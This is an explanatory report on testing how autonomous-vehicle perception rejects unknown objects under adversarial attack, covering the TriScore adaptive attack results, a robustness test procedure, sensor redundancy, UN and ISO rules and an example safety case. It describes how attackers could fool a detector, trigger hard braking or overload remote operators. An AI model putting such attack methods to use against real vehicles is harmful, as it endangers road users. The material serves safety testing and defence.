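The October 2026 paper *TriScore* reports a more convincing test, which its own detector failed. The detector combines the energy score with measures of how close the prediction is to changing and how much it varies when the image is flipped or cropped. The attack had to make a classifier mislabel a known object and get the result past the detector. At each of 40 steps, it scaled the gradient for the wrong label and the gradient for a familiar score to the same length, then combined the first with λ times the second.

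The table shows the percentage of images that were both mislabelled and accepted. The budget was 4/255, and the threshold rejected 5% of unaltered known images.

| Network | λ = 0 (classifier attack only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 26.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 24.7 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 31.0 |

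The Swin-T version looks fairly robust when the attack targets only the classifier, but an attack that also targets the detector, with the right weight, succeeds almost every time. A tester who tried only a weight of 2 would have judged three of the four versions more robust than under the classifier attack alone, so an adaptive attack needs to be tuned as carefully as the defence.

Part of the score was hard to differentiate, so the test used an approximation for that part. On unaltered images, the version under attack gave the same scores as the real detector. At least 99% of the altered images also got past several simpler detectors that the attack was not designed for. But the starting images all belonged to known classes, so the test measures confusion between known classes, not false familiarity.

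### A test procedure

These results suggest a procedure for testing a rejection step before anyone relies on it in a vehicle:

1. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it on unaltered data and keep it for every attack. Record the baseline decision and score for each object.
2. **Attack the rejection score itself.** Raise it for unknown objects in one run and lower it for known objects in another. In a third run, change a known object's label while keeping its score above the threshold.
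3. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Include every part of the defence, such as the noise or the denoising layers. Average over any randomness, restart from several points and try different weights where the attack has more than one aim.
4. **Add attacks that do not use the target's gradients.** Transfer perturbations from both defended and undefended substitutes. Run query attacks on the score and on the accept-or-reject decision.
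5. **Look for signs of a failed attack.** More steps and larger budgets should do more harm, and white-box attacks should do at least as much as the others.
6. **Combine the results for each object.** Count the object as a failure if any attack succeeded within the budget.
7. **Report both kinds of error.** Give the share of unknown objects accepted and the share of known objects rejected, before and after the attack, along with AUROC and accuracy on known classes.

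The first step rules out recalculating the rejection threshold after an attack. Many papers take this shortcut when they report the share of unknown images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. Suppose a system uses a threshold of 6, and an attack lowers every cyclist's score from 7 to 4. The vehicle now rejects all the cyclists. Recalculating lowers the threshold to 4, which accepts every cyclist and more unknown objects than before. The published figure would then show more unknown objects accepted, although the vehicle's actual error was rejecting known ones.

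The sixth step can change the result considerably. Suppose a system accepts 300 of 1,000 unknown objects before any attack. An adaptive white-box attack makes it accept another 350. A transfer attack succeeds on 100, including 40 that the white-box attack missed, and a query attack succeeds on 260, including 60 that both others missed. With all three attacks counted, the system accepts 750 of the 1,000 objects, compared with 650 for the white-box attack alone.

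## Deciding whether the whole vehicle is safe enough

A rejection step that accepts 750 of 1,000 unknown objects as known under attack performs badly, but the vehicle could still avoid most of those 750. To steer around an office chair, the vehicle only has to detect that something solid is in the lane, and the chair occupies the same space even if an attacker changes its label. This is the strongest objection to relying on open-set recognition (OSR).

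### Detecting obstacles without class labels

Lidar and radar measure the distance to whatever reflects their signals, and a pair of stereo cameras calculates it from the small shift between two images. Software can collect these measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and estimates the probability p that each cell contains something. Each cell starts at 0.5, and every measurement z updates the odds:

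new odds = old odds · P(occupied | z) / P(empty | z), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If one returned laser pulse makes a cell 70% likely to be occupied, three raise the probability to 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the probability. The calculation doesn't use object classes, so it treats a chair and a ladder alike. It assumes that the measurements are independent, so three reflections from the same cloud of exhaust would also raise the probability to 93%.

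A learned occupancy map replaces this calculation with a neural network that predicts which cells are occupied, often from camera images alone. The network doesn't need object classes, but it learned what occupied space looks like from its training scenes, so it may miss objects unlike those in them. An attacker can also use its gradients to find inputs that fool it.

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, yet they have hit chains, gates and a utility pole. Sensors that can measure occupied space therefore do not guarantee that a vehicle will avoid obstacles.

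### What occupied space leaves out

Low objects are hard to measure at a distance. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s needs 69 m to stop, including a two-second delay before it brakes. If its lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 24 cm apart at that distance, and a plank 10 cm high can lie between them. At least one beam is sure to hit the plank only when it is within about 29 m, which is the vehicle's braking distance with no delay.

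Stereo cameras have a similar problem because their distance error grows with the square of the distance:

error = Z² · e / (f · B)

Here Z is the distance, e the error in matching the two images, f the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the cameras. With e at 0.25 pixels, f at 2,000 and B at 0.3 m, the distance error is 17 cm at 20 m and 2 m at 69 m.

Some hazards, such as holes and floodwater, have no height. The Waymo vehicle in San Antonio detected the water, but it also needed to determine whether the water was too deep to drive through.

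The vehicle can also make the opposite error and brake hard for harmless debris, which endangers the vehicle behind it. A plastic bag full of air can fill as many cells as a rock. Radar helps somewhat because thin plastic reflects very little of its signal, but dry wood also reflects weakly.

Occupancy is also a poor predictor of what an object will do next. A dog standing at the kerb looks much like a rubbish bin in the grid, and both have a speed of zero. But a dog that runs at 5 m/s can cover the 3 m to the vehicle's path in 0.6 seconds. A vehicle that treated every bin as a possible dog would have to drive very slowly past all of them.

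Regulators have faced the same difficulty. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, noted in May 2026 that its draft rules list animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. An expert proposed adding animals to the definition of road users, and others asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects.

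Signs are the clearest limit of obstacle detection, which works well for objects like the chair. An occupancy grid can keep a vehicle from hitting a sign's post, but it does not show that the vehicle must stop at the line. The false stop signs and speed limits in the road experiments would therefore deceive even a vehicle with a perfect grid.

### Responding to an unknown object

Braking gently gives the vehicle more time to identify an unknown object. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s flags an object 100 m ahead and observes it for two seconds. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it is then 60 m from the object and needs 49 m to stop, including a further one-second delay, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to decide. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during those two seconds, it is 64 m away at 16 m/s and needs 34 m to stop, which leaves about 1.9 seconds. A driver 20 m behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds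 and brakes just as gently loses only 6 m of the gap.

Passing with a wider margin leaves room for the object to move sideways. An object moving at a walking pace of 1.5 m/s covers 3 m in two seconds. A slower vehicle takes longer to pass, which gives the object time to move further, so the planner has to choose speed and margin together. It also has to check that the wider path is clear.

The tracker should keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, as Uber's software did only after the Tempe crash. The planner can also avoid betting on a single label by combining forecasts:

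P(path) = Σ P(class) · P(path | class)

"Unknown" is one of the classes in this sum, and its forecast uses only the object's measured movement. If the label switches back and forth between "bicycle" and "unknown", the weights change but the object's history does not.

A remote operator can often tell a plastic bag from a rock by looking at the camera images. But a vehicle that waits ten seconds for an answer at 20 m/s travels 200 m, so it should slow down or stop before requesting help. The operator is less useful when the images do not show the needed information, such as the depth of a flood.

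The last resort is a controlled stop, which puts the vehicle in what the new UN rules for automated driving call a "mitigated risk condition". According to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a vehicle must reach this condition if a person who should take over does not respond. Where the vehicle stops matters because a stop in a fast lane exposes it to the traffic behind.

### How an attacker could exploit caution

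A vehicle that brakes hard for every unknown object gives an attacker an easy way to cause harm. The attacker could make it mistake a known object for an unknown one when another vehicle is close behind. Someone who only wants to block a street may not need a perturbation, because every sensor would detect an empty cardboard box as an obstacle.

An attack could also overload remote operators. If each of 1,000 vehicles asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, about eight operators would be busy at any time. If an attack made 200 of the vehicles ask every two minutes, their requests alone would occupy 50 operators, and a vehicle with a genuine emergency would have to wait.

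An attacker who causes frequent false alarms may also persuade the developer to weaken the response, as Uber's developers did without any attack.

One remedy is for the vehicle to slow gently when a single sensor raises an alarm, and to brake hard only if a second sensor agrees or the object is too close to wait for confirmation. This makes false alarms harder to exploit but real objects easier to hide. How much easier depends on how the sensors fail.

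### When redundant sensors fail together

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 50 of 1,000 unknown objects at the distance where braking must begin. If the misses are independent, both systems miss only 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 of the objects.

Now suppose that 40 of the objects are hard for both systems, perhaps because they are low and dark, and that each system misses 80% of them. This accounts for 32 of each system's 50 misses. The other 18 fall among the 960 easier objects. Even if the systems fail independently within each group, the number that both miss is

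40 × 0.8² + 960 × (18/960)² ≈ 26

This is about ten times the earlier figure, although each system alone is as good as before. A third system with the same pattern would reduce the joint misses only to about 20, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would give an estimate of 0.125.

The braking rule determines which attack is easier. The table assumes that misses are correlated as above and that each system independently raises false alarms for 200 of 10,000 harmless objects. The attacker controls only the camera system's output.

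| The vehicle brakes if | Hazards missed, of 1,000 | Missed when the attacker hides all of them from the camera system | False alarms, of 10,000 | False alarms when the attacker makes the camera system flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system reports a hazard | 26 | 50 | 396 | 10,000 |
| Both systems report it | 74 | 1,000 | 4 | 200 |

Neither rule is best against both attacks. A vehicle could use the first rule for gentle slowing and the second for hard braking at long range, but it should not wait for agreement when it is close to an object.

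These figures also assume that an attack on the camera system leaves the lidar system unaffected, which may not be true if both feed one network. In Sahu and colleagues' simulator tests, the other sensors gave little protection when an attack blurred the camera images.

Two separate camera networks may also share a pretrained model, which makes an attack on one more likely to work on the other, as Mamede and colleagues found with deepfake detectors. Shared training data can make networks fail together even without an attack. If no annotator labelled a chain across a driveway, networks for both sensors may learn to ignore chains. A camera network that learned to detect occupied space from lidar data can miss the same objects the lidar misses.

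An assessor should therefore count joint misses by showing the same objects to all the systems at the same moment. Multiplying separately measured miss rates assumes that the systems fail independently, which the test should establish. To show with 95% confidence that both systems miss the same object fewer than 2.5 times in 1,000, the assessor would need to test about 1,200 varied objects without a joint miss.

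### What the rules require for unknown hazards

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A UN official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

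*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft as requiring a vehicle to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving task. The vehicle must also not cause a collision, and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The 2018 Uber software would have failed that last requirement, because it did not brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of an impact but not prevent it. Before the vote, GRVA mostly renumbered and tidied the draft, but it also amended the requirements for fallback and data recording.

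The rules set no numerical performance targets and require no particular technology, so a manufacturer could comply without using open-set recognition. The manufacturer has to show that the system creates no unreasonable risk by presenting a safety case, which is a structured set of claims supported by arguments and evidence. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group that supported adoption, objected that nobody has defined this benchmark in measurable terms. It also objected that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough, which it said creates an "infinite test space". This second objection is partly valid for unknown objects, because no list can contain all of them. But a manufacturer can foresee kinds of object without naming each one, and can test a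 range of heights, materials and movements.

Authorities may run their own confirmatory tests but do not have to. A guidance document that GRVA was still revising in September could settle some of these questions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the document's possible adoption date.

National rules will differ. China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

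The international standard ISO 21448:2022 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a fault-free detector that misses a chair. Developers who follow it search for unknown scenarios that could be hazardous and reduce the risk that remains. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a provisional specification that ISO can later replace with a full standard, extends safety work to the errors of AI components.

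### What the rules require for deliberate attack

The main rule on attacks is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers vehicle cybersecurity. Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The approval authority then tests a sample of the measures, focusing on high risks. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report at least once a year.

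It is unclear whether this regulation covers an altered object beside the road. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but a picture that a detector mistakes for a stop sign doesn't touch any component, and the regulation's list of threats does not include adversarial inputs. The closest entries are interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The regulation's example of such manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

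The protection the regulation lists for manipulated sensors is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does nothing against an attacker who never touches the vehicle. However, the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" and find another protection when the listed one is insufficient. The list also includes comparing data from different sources as a possible protection against manipulated sensor data. An authority could reasonably use these clauses to ask for a test with altered objects.

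The regulation is more clearly relevant to how an attacker prepares. It lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle as a threat, and it requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers. Both provisions are relevant to an attacker who buys a perception unit to study it, although a determined attacker could query the unit without extracting anything.

ISO/SAE 21434:2021 gives manufacturers a process for identifying threats, rating their risk and choosing protections, but it prescribes no particular solution. ISO 21448 does not cover cyberattacks. With this division, an altered chair can go unaddressed if the safety team regards it as an attack and the security team regards it as a perception error.

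| Document | Status in December 2026 | Unknown hazards | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Adopted; expected to enter into force in January 2027 | Safety case covering foreseeable situations | General cybersecurity requirements |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force | Not its subject | Risk assessment, protection and testing |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Published, voluntary | Search for hazardous scenarios | Outside its scope |
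| ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Published, voluntary | Not its subject | Process for assessing and treating threats |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published, voluntary and provisional | Errors of AI components | No set attack test |

None of these documents appears to require a test of whether a system still rejects unknown objects under attack. Regulation No. 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 only as examples of what an authority's staff should know, so it makes neither compulsory.

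The reporting rules may leave a similar gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit. The earlier wording covered only units that an attacker had compromised. Even under the proposed wording, a manufacturer could still argue that a deceptive picture does not threaten any control unit.

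### An example safety argument

Consider a driverless taxi that drives on mapped city streets at up to 14 m/s (50 km/h) and uses cameras, lidar and radar. With a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 28 m to stop. Its lidar obstacle detector uses no class labels and shares no network with the cameras. The developer could base the safety case for unknown objects on the following claims.

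| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi reports any solid object at least 20 cm high in its path from 40 m away | Closed-track approaches to objects absent from all training labels, including thin and dark ones | An object of that height that it repeatedly reports only from less than 28 m |
| A wrong or changing label cannot remove a measured obstacle from the planner's path check | Recorded drives replayed with false labels inserted | One replay in which a label alone makes the taxi drive into the obstacle |
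| The camera and lidar systems together miss fewer than 2.5 in 1,000 such objects | 1,200 varied objects shown to both systems, with no joint miss | A group of objects that both systems tend to miss |
| No attack within the stated threat model causes a collision with a test object | The robustness test procedure, followed by physical attacks on a soft dummy | A repeatable attack that prevents a timely stop |
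| The taxi brakes hard without need less than once per 10,000 km | 30,000 km of representative driving without such an event | A higher rate in service, or a harmless object that reliably triggers hard braking |
| The taxi stays out of floods and other flat hazards that it cannot measure | Tests of its route restrictions and weather data | A taxi that enters a flooded road |

OSR plays a small part in this argument. If the system labels the chair a "car", the lidar still detects an obstacle, and under the second claim the planner cannot assume that the "car" will drive away. Labels can make the taxi more cautious but cannot remove an obstacle. As a result, the taxi will sometimes stop for a large plastic bag, which makes the limit on hard braking more difficult to meet.

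The argument also lacks a claim about solid objects lower than 20 cm, although a brick can damage a vehicle or make it swerve. The developer would need separate evidence that the taxi can drive over such objects safely or detect them with its cameras. The argument needs another claim for false signs, perhaps based on comparing each sign with the map.

The claim about attacks is likely to become outdated first, because a new attack method can disprove it even if the taxi hasn't changed. The developer should repeat the attack tests whenever it retrains a model or researchers publish a stronger attack. The developer can use the annual report under Regulation No. 155 as a fixed date for checking whether either has happened.

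The taxi does not necessarily have to come off the road if testing disproves a safety claim. If testers found an object that the taxi reported only from 20 m away, the detection claim would fail at 14 m/s. At 10 m/s the taxi needs only 17 m to stop, so the developer could lower its top speed while repairing the detector and repeating the tests.
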